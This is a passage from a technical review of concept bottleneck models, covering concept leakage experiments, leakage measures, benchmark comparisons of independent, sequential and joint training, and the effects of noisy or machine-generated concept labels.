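| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A similar network that received all 784 pixels reached 99%. As the number of concepts grows, the soft scores recover more of the image, while the gain from the true zeros and ones levels off at about 78%.

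The information behind that 78% is in the concept labels themselves, so it is not leakage under the definitions in the previous section. The result may also not generalize to other random concepts, because all the weights here are positive. Each concept therefore partly measures how much ink an image contains, and a handwritten 0 or 6 usually has more ink than a 1 or 7. The result is still a reason not to judge concepts by accuracy alone, since a large enough set can predict the label well without meaning anything to a person.

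How much information the scores carry also depends on their form. In a task with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy. With the same concepts and data, a sequential model reached 95.9% when g could output any real number, and 89.5% when a sigmoid confined its outputs to between 0 and 1. The sigmoid distorts the distances between examples, which makes the label harder to recover.

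### A task with one concept missing

Leaked information can also substitute for a concept that nobody labelled. Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent coordinates for each example and computed seven input features from them. The three concepts indicate whether each coordinate is positive, and the label is 1 if at least two coordinates are positive. They then trained a joint model with a two-unit bottleneck and labels for only the first two concepts.

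The two known concepts determine the label when they agree, but when they disagree, which happens half the time, the label depends entirely on the missing concept. The best possible accuracy from these two concepts is therefore 75%. The paper's text gives the maximum as about 83%, but its predictor, trained on the two true concepts, reached 75%.

Its main comparison uses the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true concepts gave an AUC of 0.875, and the joint model reached 0.999. The joint model's accuracy stayed above 90% with λ at 0.1 or below, but large values reduced it considerably.

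To find where the extra information was, Mahinpei and colleagues tested how well each unit alone predicted each concept. The three concepts are independent, so a unit that represented only its own concept would have an AUC of 0.5 on the other two. Each of the two units predicted the unlabelled concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Even when they labelled all three concepts and gave the model three units, individual units still predicted concepts they were not supposed to represent, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67.

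Adding a third, unlabelled unit to learn the missing concept only partly kept that concept out of the two labelled units. Their AUC for the missing concept fell from about 0.75 to between 0.68 and 0.69, close to the level with all three concepts labelled. The joint objective doesn't require the unlabelled unit to encode the missing concept, nor does it penalize the labelled units for encoding it too.

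The free unit's own AUC for the missing concept averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, but with the order reversed, so the unit may have tracked the concept backwards in some runs. A user could not know in advance what a high value meant. Verghese and colleagues also found that, with a free channel of this kind, correcting the labelled concepts did harm more often as the label depended more on unlabelled concepts.

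Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, which removes the correlations between units and aligns chosen units with concepts. The task was to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned one unit with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left out "is 3". Most training runs failed to align both concepts well, so they examined one that succeeded. A small network given the output of any single unit could still predict any of the three concepts with more than 95% accuracy.

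Decorrelation didn't prevent this for two reasons. First, zero correlation rules out only a straight-line relationship. A number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, yet determines it completely. Second, each unit in this network produces a grid of values, while the usual checks of purity reduce the grid to one number. The final layer received only the average of each grid, so the 95% measures what the units contain, which may be more than the model used to predict the label.

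### Testing the measures of leakage

These experiments detect leakage by comparing accuracy with a ceiling. The information-theoretic measures in the previous section are meant to quantify leakage more generally, but they first had to be checked to see whether they gave sensible values.

Makonnen and colleagues tested their leakage estimate on synthetic data, without training a concept model. They generated random features, used some to set the true concepts, and mixed others into the simulated concept predictions as deliberate leakage. The label depended on both the true concepts and the leaked features. They created 30 levels of leakage by moving features from the leaked group to the group that set the concepts. As leakage decreased, their estimate fell as expected in nearly all settings, though much more smoothly in some than in others.

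The estimate is the difference between the losses of two classifiers, so it depends on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, gave the steadiest results. A small neural network was less stable when the data were noisy. With a random forest, which averages many separately built trees, the estimate often changed little between leakage levels and was frequently negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The negative estimates likely arise because one classifier receives twice as many inputs as the other. With few examples, that classifier can overfit, which raises its loss and lowers the estimate.

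Leakage estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that a narrow bottleneck has less room to represent the concepts faithfully. But no model learned the scores, so the difference could equally come from the difficulty of estimating leakage with 400 inputs instead of 100. They also had no exact value to compare the estimates with, and checked only whether they moved in the right direction. This supports using the measure to rank similar models more than it supports any particular estimate.

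Parisini and colleagues tested their two scores, one for concept-task leakage and one for inter-concept leakage, on models trained on an extended version of the three-coordinate task and on two collections of computer-generated images of simple shapes. Hard models, which have no leakage by their definition, scored close to zero on all the datasets. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, gave the same models clearly positive values.

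They then compared two soft models, trained with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, that both had perfect concept and task accuracy on one shape dataset. The model with the smaller λ responded much worse to interventions, and the leakage scores correctly ranked it as leakier. Across 60 or 70 models per dataset, the correlation between concept-task leakage and poor response to interventions ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. The paper calls this correlation significant on all six datasets, but the weakest has a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

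Both groups found that leakage falls as λ rises. Makonnen and colleagues saw this in a preliminary experiment with joint models on synthetic data. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage stops falling before it reaches zero, and that its minimum is higher for models that pass logits than for those that pass probabilities. Above a λ of about 10, models sometimes failed to learn the label properly, and on one dataset leakage rose again.

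Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons, but with strong concept supervision the leakage added little accuracy. On the three-coordinate task, the two remaining true concepts gave 78.6% accuracy, and a soft model with λ = 10 reached 79.9%. Using an f that was too simple for the task had a larger effect. On one shape dataset, a linear f reached 85.9% with a complete set of true concepts, while a soft model with a linear f reached 99.8% at λ = 1.

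Parisini and colleagues estimate information from the distances between neighbouring data points and repeat the training on five splits of the data. Because their scores involve only one or two concept values at a time, the confidence intervals are usually narrow enough to distinguish the models. The method becomes biased when each concept is a long list of numbers, so they don't use these scores to compare such models.

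*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes existing synthetic datasets for concept models as limited and often built for one specific question. It compares the properties that experimenters can vary in these datasets, such as missing concept labels, and finds that both groups' datasets offer few settings. The measures checked on them could behave differently under conditions that nobody has tried.

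### Locating leakage with a decision tree

A single score for a whole model doesn't show which predictions depend on leakage. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) find these predictions by using a decision tree as the label predictor. The tree sorts each example through yes-or-no questions until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf.

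They first train the tree on the true concepts, with a minimum number of examples per leaf. When the true concepts can't usefully split a leaf further, they try to split it using g's probabilities for the concepts already used on the path to that leaf. The minimum leaf size stays the same, so a new split is possible only because the probabilities contain information that the true values lack. They estimate the leakage at that split as the resulting drop in uncertainty about the label, measured in bits.

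They demonstrated this on handwritten sixes, eights and nines, with length, thickness and width as concepts, each sorted into small, medium and large. Of the tree's 15 leaves, scores from a sequentially trained g extended three, and scores from a joint model extended six. At one leaf, the true concepts gave an accuracy of 45%. Sequential scores raised it to 58% and reduced uncertainty by 0.23 bits, while joint scores raised it to 81% and reduced uncertainty by 0.97 bits. For comparison, three equally likely digits have 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The coarse categories may explain the extra information, since two digits can both count as "large" in length while g's probabilities still reflect which is longer.

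The accuracy gained from joint scores also shrinks as λ rises. On all ten digits, a tree with hard concepts was 47% accurate. Extending it with joint scores raised accuracy to 83% at λ = 0.1, 67% at λ = 1 and 51% at λ = 100. On the bird photographs, total leakage fell as Ragkousis and Parbhoo added more groups of concepts. The size of these estimates depends on the minimum leaf size and on which splits the tree finds, so the method is better at locating leakage than at measuring all of it.

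In one example from the bird data, the available concepts can't separate the red-bellied woodpecker from the red-headed woodpecker. The extended tree separates them by testing whether g's probability for "solid breast pattern" is below 70%. Both species have the same annotated value for this concept, so the rule depends on g's confidence rather than the annotated breast pattern. If a person looked at the bird and replaced g's probability with the annotated value, the rule would no longer separate the two species.

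## Benchmark accuracy of independent, sequential and joint models

To measure how accurate the three training schemes are on realistic problems, researchers train a model with each scheme on the same data and compare test errors. Koh and colleagues did this first, with knee x-rays and bird photographs.

### The original comparison

Lower is better for every number in the table. The knee errors are root mean squared errors, with the grade measured on a scale of 0 to 3 and the concepts in standard deviations. The bird errors are the percentages of species and concept values predicted incorrectly. The standard model doesn't predict concepts, so its concept errors come from probes.

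| Model | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Standard without the narrow layer | 0.443 | – | 17.3% | – |
| Multi-task | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

Koh and colleagues describe the bottleneck models as comparable to standard models, but the results differ between the two datasets. On the knee dataset, the sequential and joint models beat the standard model by 0.023, a small gap, but larger than the variation between training runs. The independent model's results varied too much between runs to tell whether it differed from the standard model. On the bird dataset, all three bottleneck models did worse than the standard model. The independent model misidentified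 6.5 more birds per hundred, or 37% more. The joint model's gap was almost two thirds smaller.

The multi-task network is a better comparison for measuring the bottleneck's own effect on accuracy, because it also learns from the concept labels but doesn't have to predict through them. On the knee data it reached 0.425, so concept labels can provide most of the improvement over the standard model without a bottleneck. On the bird data it beat the joint model by 3.7 percentage points.

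The joint results use λ = 1 for the knee data and λ = 0.01 for the bird data. Koh and colleagues required high concept accuracy when choosing λ but gave no cut-off. On the knee data, they found little trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy. On the bird data, joint models with a low enough λ had lower species error, so the joint model's lead there depends partly on how much concept error the designer will accept.

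The joint model's lead also depends on passing logits to f. When a joint bird model with the same λ passed probabilities instead, its error was 22.4%, which cut its lead over the sequential model from 4.4 points to 1.9. Koh and colleagues suspect that squeezing the scores between 0 and 1 makes training harder. Logits may also lower the error by making leakage easier, as described in the section on theory.

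### Why the bottleneck cost accuracy only on the birds

Koh and colleagues do not answer this question, but differences between the datasets suggest an answer. The error of 0.16 with the radiologists' own ratings showed that the ten knee concepts leave out little that matters for the grade.

The knee concepts also add information during training. They are labeled separately for each x-ray, so each rating provides information about that x-ray that the grade does not. The bird concepts are labeled by species, so they add nothing about an individual photograph beyond its species label and only show the network which species share a trait.

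The bird task also demands more of the concept predictor. An error of 3.4% across 112 concepts means about four wrong values per photograph, and f must still choose among 200 species, some of which look very alike. (Always answering "absent" would give a concept error of about 10%.)

The linear analysis described earlier only partly explains the knee result. In that analysis, a bottleneck helps most when the concepts are few and less noisy than the label. Ten concepts are few compared with the pixels of an x-ray, but they are probably no less noisy than the grade, because most of them had one reader and the grade had two.

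The choice of concepts also helped the knee models. Koh and colleagues dropped the eight rare concepts partly because including them made the grade predictions worse. A hospital that needed those concepts in its explanations might therefore get less accurate predictions than the table shows.

### Fewer training images and changed backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also retrained the models on random subsets of the data. On the knee dataset, a sequential model trained on about 25% of the data did about as well as the standard model trained on all of it. On the bird dataset, the joint and standard models were the most accurate at every subset size, with the joint model slightly ahead when data were scarce.

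In the knee result, the concept bottleneck model needs fewer x-rays than the standard model but more labels. It uses a quarter of the training set, about 5,300 x-rays, each with a grade and ten concept values, which makes roughly 59,000 labels. The standard model uses 21,340 x-rays with one grade each. Koh and colleagues argue that this tradeoff can make sense in medicine, where a new x-ray may require an expensive or invasive procedure but a doctor can add ratings to an x-ray that already needs reading.

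The other test used TravelingBirds, a dataset made by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own type of background, so a model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. At test time the backgrounds were reassigned, so each species appeared against a different type.

The standard model's error was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the independent and joint models and 49.6% for the sequential model. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. Black wings, for example, occur in many species and so appear against many backgrounds. The background therefore predicts wing colour poorly, even though it perfectly predicts species in training.

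The bottleneck models still misclassified almost half the birds, and their concept error was about 7%, twice the usual level. The joint model's four-point lead over the independent model also disappeared. Koh and colleagues designed the test so that the background tracked the label more closely than it tracked the concepts, and they don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection. If every photograph of a black wing had the same background, a concept predictor could learn to rely on the background too.

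### Hard and autoregressive models

Havasi and colleagues repeated the bird comparison and added models with hard concepts. They also used a hospital task based on MIMIC-III, a database of patient records. The model predicts an early warning score from 0 to 15, which rises as a patient's vital signs move away from normal. The 22 concepts include "mild hypotension" and "severe fever". The database has no concept labels, so Havasi and colleagues generated them using rules.

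Their concept accuracy counts a case as correct only if every concept is right, which is much stricter than Koh and colleagues' average over concepts. Higher values are better in this table.

| Model | Birds: species right | Birds: all concepts right | Hospital: score right | Hospital: all concepts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft independent | 72.8% | 48.1% | 45.9% | 38.7% |
| Soft sequential | 73.9% | 46.1% | 47.6% | 38.7% |
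| Soft joint, λ = 1 | 75.4% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 38.7% |
| Soft joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Soft joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% | 47.9% | 32.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% | 46.6% | 38.7% |
| Hard autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% | 48.5% | 41.0% |

Joint training again gives the highest accuracy among the soft models. On the bird data, it is 1.5 points ahead of sequential training at λ = 1, which fits the expectation that a large λ makes the two schemes alike. At λ = 0.1 the lead grows to 8.8 points with no loss of concept accuracy. Leakage is still possible, because it can occur without changing concept accuracy.

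At λ = 0.01, the model almost never predicts every concept correctly, but it predicts the species correctly 82.1% of the time. Koh and colleagues used the same λ and found a lower average concept error than with the other training schemes. Requiring every concept to be correct is a stricter measure than average error, which explains some of this disagreement but probably not all of it. If concept errors occurred at random, an average error of 3.1% would leave about 3% of photographs with no mistakes. The two groups may also have weighted the concept loss differently, since Koh and colleagues gave extra weight to predicting rare concepts.

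The hard autoregressive model predicts the 112 concepts in a fixed order, each with its own small network. An image network first turns the photograph into a list of features. From these, the first small network estimates the probability that the first concept is present, and the model draws a 1 with that probability or a 0 otherwise. Each later network does the same using the features and all the earlier draws. Then f estimates the probability of each species from the 112 drawn values. The model repeats the process 200 times and averages the species probabilities.

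In symbols, the probability of a whole list is

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

In training, each small network receives the true values of the earlier concepts, so no draws are needed.

The order matters because concepts are correlated. Suppose a photograph fits two species equally well, and they differ in ten concepts. An ordinary hard model gives each of the ten a probability of 0.5 and draws them separately, so only one draw in 512 matches either species. The rest describe birds that don't exist, and such combinations were absent from f's training data. An autoregressive model can draw the first concept at random and condition the other nine on it, so that half of its draws describe one species and half describe the other.

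The class-level bird labels make the autoregressive method look especially good. Each species has its own list of concept values, so the later networks can infer the likely species from the first few concepts and fill in the rest, including the colour of a belly that the photograph doesn't show. Getting every concept right therefore amounts to identifying the species, and the two accuracies are almost equal, at 81.4% and 81.7%. In the hospital task, the method raised concept accuracy by only 2.3 points.

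The gap between the ordinary hard model and the soft independent model is also hard to interpret, because the two differed in architecture and training length. On the bird data, the hard model's f had an extra layer of 200 units, while the soft models used a linear f. The hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the autoregressive model for 200, compared with 60 for the soft models.

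The concept accuracies suggest that training length mattered. Hard and soft independent models train g on the same objective, so using hard concepts can't by itself explain why one g got every concept right for 68.0% of the birds and the other for 48.1%. In the hospital task, both models trained for 20 passes and had an f of the same size. Their concept accuracies were identical, and the hard model's lead in task accuracy was 0.7 points, compared with 6.7 points on the bird task.

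### Whether the ranking holds in later work

Zhang and colleagues describe joint training as often the most accurate scheme, independent training as weaker, and sequential training as a compromise. Later comparisons mostly support the claim about joint training.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) trained sequential and joint models on both of Koh and colleagues' datasets. On the knee dataset, joint training had an error of 0.38 and sequential training 0.41, whereas Koh and colleagues had found a tie. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) compared all three training schemes on the bird dataset and on AwA2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, described by 85 attributes. With clean labels, joint training was the most accurate on AwA2.

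*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compares independent and joint training on the bird dataset, AwA2 and aPY, another image dataset with labelled attributes. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports results for independent and sequential models on the bird dataset. The table gives task accuracy, using the soft models where a paper tested both soft and hard ones. A dash means the paper doesn't include that type of model or gives no exact figure.

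| Comparison | Dataset | Independent | Sequential | Joint | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Birds | 76.0% | 75.7% | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Havasi and colleagues | Birds | 72.8% | 73.9% | 75.4–82.7% | – |
| Sinha and colleagues | Birds | – | 76% | 81% | – |
| *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* | Birds | 70.4% | 69.9% | – | – |
| Galliamov and colleagues | Birds | 63.9% | – | 70.8% | 91.9% |
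| Galliamov and colleagues | AwA2 | 85.2% | – | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Galliamov and colleagues | aPY | 79.2% | – | 79.7% | 86.6% |
| Park and colleagues | AwA2 | 86.5% | – | 88.8% | – |

Joint training is the most accurate scheme in every row that includes it, though its lead on aPY is only half a point. Independent and sequential training differ by about a point or less, and which one is ahead changes from paper to paper. Results for a single scheme vary more than that between papers. Sequential accuracy on the bird dataset ranges from 69.9% to 76%, and *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports 73.0%. Comparing a sequential model from one paper with an independent model from another is therefore weak evidence about which scheme is more accurate.

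Two results suggest that joint training does not always have a clear advantage. The main model in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* is trained jointly and has several label predictors, each using a larger set of concepts than the last. It reached 73.2% on the birds with all 112 concepts, while a version that prevented label errors from changing g reached 73.8%. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which looks for defects in images, found that joint and independent training performed similarly, with joint training slightly better at separating defective from normal images.

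The effect of joint training on concept accuracy is less consistent. Koh and colleagues found that joint training gave a slightly lower concept error on the birds than the other schemes. Sinha and colleagues found an error of 13% for joint training and 7% for sequential, but they used λ = 0.001, a tenth of the value Koh and colleagues used. Park and colleagues found 7.6% for joint training and 3.5% for the other two schemes, but their joint model also had a learning rate ten times smaller, so the scheme was not the only difference between the models.

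Galliamov and colleagues trained the hard and soft models for 100 passes. On the birds, hard independent training reached 64.4% accuracy and soft independent training reached 63.9%. This small difference is further evidence that much of the gap in Havasi and colleagues' bird results came from training length and the size of f. Their autoregressive model still did clearly better than both, at 76.1%.

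The accuracy lost to the bottleneck varies widely. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model trails their standard model by 2.4 points. Galliamov and colleagues' trails by 21, because their standard model is much stronger than Koh and colleagues' and their joint model is much weaker. On aPY, penalizing the information that concepts keep about the input raised soft joint accuracy from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%, close to the standard model's. A large gap can therefore reflect poor training of the bottleneck as well as information the concepts leave out.

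### Accuracy without meaningful concepts

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, 2026) measured how much accuracy the bottleneck lost on a small, realistic dataset, then tested whether accuracy depended on the concepts being right. The dataset has 484 photographs of sheep faces with three levels of pain. The eight concepts are states of the ears, eyes and nose from a clinical pain scale, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed", and annotators had labelled each visible part separately.

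The main measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It suits this dataset because a model that always answers "no pain" would be right 69% of the time but have a kappa of 0. Averaged over five splits of the data, the jointly trained bottleneck had a kappa of 0.524, compared with 0.578 for a model that combined image features with descriptions of the clinical signs and 0.609 for a plain image model. The bottleneck's kappa was 0.05 to 0.09 lower than theirs, about one standard deviation across the splits, and Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán don't claim that the individual differences are significant.

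The measured loss in accuracy depends on which models are compared. Unlike the plain image model, the bottleneck model shares information between parts of the face before it scores the concepts. Without that sharing, the bottleneck model's kappa fell to 0.446, which is 0.163 below the plain model's, but its concept accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.1%, probably because the score for an ear no longer depended on the eyes and nose.

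Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán then removed the concept labels from training and kept the rest of the design, so the classifier still received only eight numbers with clinical names. Kappa hardly changed, at 0.528, but concept accuracy fell from 80.1% to 10.9%. The pain results alone therefore could not show which model's explanations described the sheep.

Comparing task accuracy can show how much a bottleneck reduces it, if the models have the same data and similar training. Task accuracy doesn't show whether the units represent the concepts they are named after, or whether f relies on those concepts. It also doesn't guarantee that correcting the predicted concepts will improve the task predictions, so researchers test interventions separately.

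Concept accuracy helps answer the first of these questions, but it needs to be compared with a baseline. On the sheep data, always predicting the most common state of each part would have scored 86.9%, higher than the bottleneck's 80.1%. However, the bottleneck detected 58.7% of the partly closed eyes, a sign of pain that this baseline would always miss. Concept accuracy also depends on the labels used to measure it. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), bird models trained on class-level labels scored 94.6% against those labels but 81.1% against labels for the individual photographs.

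## Noisy and machine-generated concept labels

The bird models' two concept scores, 94.6% and 81.1%, differ because the dataset has two sets of concept labels that often disagree about the same photograph. Such errors and inconsistencies, called label noise, come from human annotators and from the AI models that now often label concepts in their place.

### How noise reaches each half of the model

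All three training schemes fit g to the annotated concepts, so annotation noise always affects g. Independent training also fits f to these annotations, so f learns from the wrong values. In sequential and joint training, f can learn to give less weight to concepts that noise has made unreliable. Joint training also lets the task loss move g's scores away from the faulty annotations.

Suppose annotators flip each yes-or-no label with probability γ. With the cross-entropy loss, g learns to predict the probability of the noisy label. If the concept's true probability is p, the best g outputs

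γ + (1 − 2γ)p

At γ = 0.4, a concept that is certainly present gets a score of 0.6 and one that is certainly absent gets 0.4. Rounding would still give the right answers, but the gap between the scores has shrunk from 1 to 0.2, so small errors in g push many more scores across the threshold. A sequential f can adapt to the narrow range by using larger weights, but an independent f cannot because it is fitted to zeros and ones.

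Label noise is worst for rare concepts. If 5% of images show a trait, flipping a random 40% of its labels marks the trait as present in 41% of images, and only about 7% of those marks are correct.

### Two sets of labels for the same birds

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* compares the class-level bird labels with the online workers' original labels for the same 112 concepts. The two sets agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers marked as definite discards nearly half the pairs but raises agreement only to about 84%, so the workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement.

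Some disagreements arise because a photograph hides a trait that the species has, such as its leg colour. Others come from the majority vote, which erases differences between males and females of a species. Workers also made mistakes, such as describing a bird's tail when only its head is visible. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked the concept as present but the class-level label is "absent".

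Class-level labels also change what concept accuracy measures. Because every photograph of a species has the same 112 values, a g that recognises the species can output that species' list and score 100%, even when the tail is outside the frame. A g that reported exactly what the workers saw would score only 82%. The audit concludes that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting traits that the photograph doesn't show. The workers' mistakes weaken this argument somewhat, since a perfect observer might agree with the class-level labels more often than the workers did.

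The audit then trains classifiers to name the species from the workers' labels alone. The best of them, a small neural network, correctly names the species in 37.5% of the test photographs. This is far below the accuracy of most bottleneck models on this dataset, but a model that uses its concepts properly could also exceed it. Only one worker labelled each photograph, and a concept predictor g trained on thousands of photographs can average out some of the workers' errors. It can also represent how strongly striped a wing is, whereas the worker could only answer yes or no. The classifier also had only about 24 training examples per species, so more data might raise its accuracy. The audit treats 37.5% as the centre of a rough reference band.

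A joint model trained on the class-level labels identified the species of 72.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 58.2% for one trained on the per-image labels. Concept AUC was 0.89 with class-level labels and 0.64 with per-image labels, so the per-image labels are much harder to predict. The per-image model's species accuracy was still about 21 points above the reference figure. The audit traces this extra accuracy with probes and by blurring parts of the bird, which both test whether concept scores are faithful.

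### Flipping concept labels on purpose

Natural noise is hard to study because nobody knows which labels are wrong. Park and colleagues therefore treated the class-level bird labels as correct and flipped each label with a fixed probability before training. The table shows accuracy on the bird dataset. Independent and sequential training use the same concept predictor g, so their concept accuracy is identical.

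| Labels flipped | Species right, independent | Species right, sequential | Species right, joint | Concepts right, independent and sequential | Concepts right, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 75.2% | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 59.3% | 69.2% | 91.6% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 59.8% | 89.1% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 50.1% | 85.4% | 57.3% |

With clean labels, the independent model reached 74.3%. The ranking fits the explanation above, in which sequential training loses less accuracy than independent training because f adapts to g's errors, and joint training loses the least. At 40% noise, the sequential model's accuracy collapses too, because g's predictions no longer contain enough information for f. On the AwA2 animal photographs, the sequential model reached 70.1% at that noise level, compared with 41.9% for the independent model. AwA2 has about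 750 photographs per class and the bird dataset about 60, so g has many more examples over which to average out the errors.

The joint model maintains its classification accuracy by giving up accuracy on the concepts. With 40% of concept labels flipped, it classifies half the birds correctly, but only 57.3% of its concept values are right, compared with 60% of the noisy labels it was trained on. The joint model's lower learning rate may explain part of the contrast.

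A concept accuracy of 85.4% also looks better than it is, because most of the 112 concepts are absent from any one species and always answering "absent" would score well too. The errors are mainly in about 23% of the concepts, which Park and colleagues call susceptible. At 40% noise, accuracy on these falls to 39.6%, while the rest stay at 98.6%. So g usually gets the susceptible concepts wrong, probably because it has stopped detecting traits that the bird does have. These concepts also matter most to f. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights are all susceptible.

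Flipping the species labels instead of the concept labels did little damage. Park and colleagues attribute this to f being a single linear layer, which has limited capacity to fit wrong labels.

Their intervention tests help to separate the damage to f from the damage to g. When a user corrects every concept, g no longer affects the prediction, so any remaining errors come from f. With every concept corrected, the independent model reached 99.8% accuracy when trained on clean labels, and 98.4%, 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1% when 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels were flipped. Up to 30% noise, most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from the values that g supplies. At 40%, f is so badly damaged that correcting all 112 concepts leaves the model less accurate than the clean model with no corrections. A few wrong corrections by users barely affected the clean model's accuracy but reduced that of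 the noisy models much more.

### Proposed remedies

Park and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each training step at nearby weights chosen to raise the loss. This favours solutions that are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. The method raised the independent model's species accuracy by 4.7 points with clean labels, 3.9 points at 20% noise and 1.0 point at 40%. It therefore seems to improve training in general more than it counteracts label noise.

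Choosing which concepts to correct at test time worked better. At 20% noise, correcting g's five least certain concept predictions raised accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, while correcting five at random raised it to 56.2%. At 40% noise, even correcting the ten least certain predictions brought accuracy to only 10.7%.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* changes the concept loss instead. For each concept, training samples a value from the model's prediction and moves the prediction towards the label only if the sampled value differs from it. This requires only that the label be better than the sampled value, which is a weaker assumption than that the label is correct.

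This reduces the influence of wrong labels, but unevenly. If the model gives the labelled value a probability π, the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss with respect to the concept's logit has magnitude 1 − π, while the new loss gives an average magnitude of (1 − π)². At π = 0.5 the gradient is halved. At π = 0.1, when the model confidently disagrees with the label, it only drops from 0.9 to 0.81. A wrong label therefore keeps most of its influence when the model is confidently right. Correct labels also lose some influence.

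The paper tested the loss on joint bird models with more realistic noise, flipping 10% of the labels workers were most certain about and up to 40% of those they were least certain about. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.3% with the ordinary loss and from 80.0% to 79.3% with the new one, so most of the new loss's advantage was present without the added noise. The paper suggests that even the original data are noisy during training, because randomly cropping a photograph can remove the trait that its label describes. When the paper flipped labels at a uniform rate, models trained with the new loss also responded better to interventions, though their response was much worse at a rate of 40%.

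### Wrong labels that are consistent

Random flips are a poor model of the mistakes that machines make. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to label the bird concepts for each species and then trained a model on its answers. The answers matched the human labels only 21.8% of the time, yet the model reached 68.5% accuracy. That is 5.8 points below the model trained on human labels and well above the 57.7% that the independent model reached after random flips to 10% of them. (The 21.8% probably measures overlap among the concepts marked as present, because marking everything absent would match most of the labels.)

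ChatGPT's mistakes do less harm because they are the same for every photograph of a species. If its list for the crow is wrong, g can still learn to predict that list from photographs of crows. A model can therefore identify species accurately even when it is trained on inaccurate concept labels.

### Labels from vision-language models

Many newer systems label each image automatically with a vision-language model, often CLIP. CLIP converts images and phrases into lists of numbers, and is trained on captioned images to give matching pairs similar lists. The similarity between a photograph and the phrase "red wing" then serves as a concept score. Some designs train g to reproduce these scores, while others pass them straight to f. Developers usually fit f afterwards, as in sequential training.

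*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compared such systems with a baseline bottleneck trained on expert labels. Every system received the experts' list of concepts, but only the baseline received their labels. The three tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated scenes (Shapes3d), predict a celebrity's recorded gender from a photograph (CelebA) and name a bird's species.

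The quality of the machine labels varied greatly between tasks. On the birds, the object detector Grounding DINO reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90 against the expert labels, while CLIP reached 0.53 and 0.58. On Shapes3d, CLIP reached only 0.32 and 0.30. Debole and colleagues suspect that artificial scenes differ too much from the images these models were trained on.

Each cell below gives the F1 score for the final label, followed by the AUC for the concepts. F1 combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect model.

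| Model | Source of concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | Experts | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| Simple baseline | LLaVA, answering yes or no | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

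The label-free model almost matches the expert-trained one on every task, although its concept predictions are far worse. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models use different image networks. The concept AUCs are also odd, since a value of 0.25 would normally mean that the scores rank images backwards, which is hard to explain across 112 concepts. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

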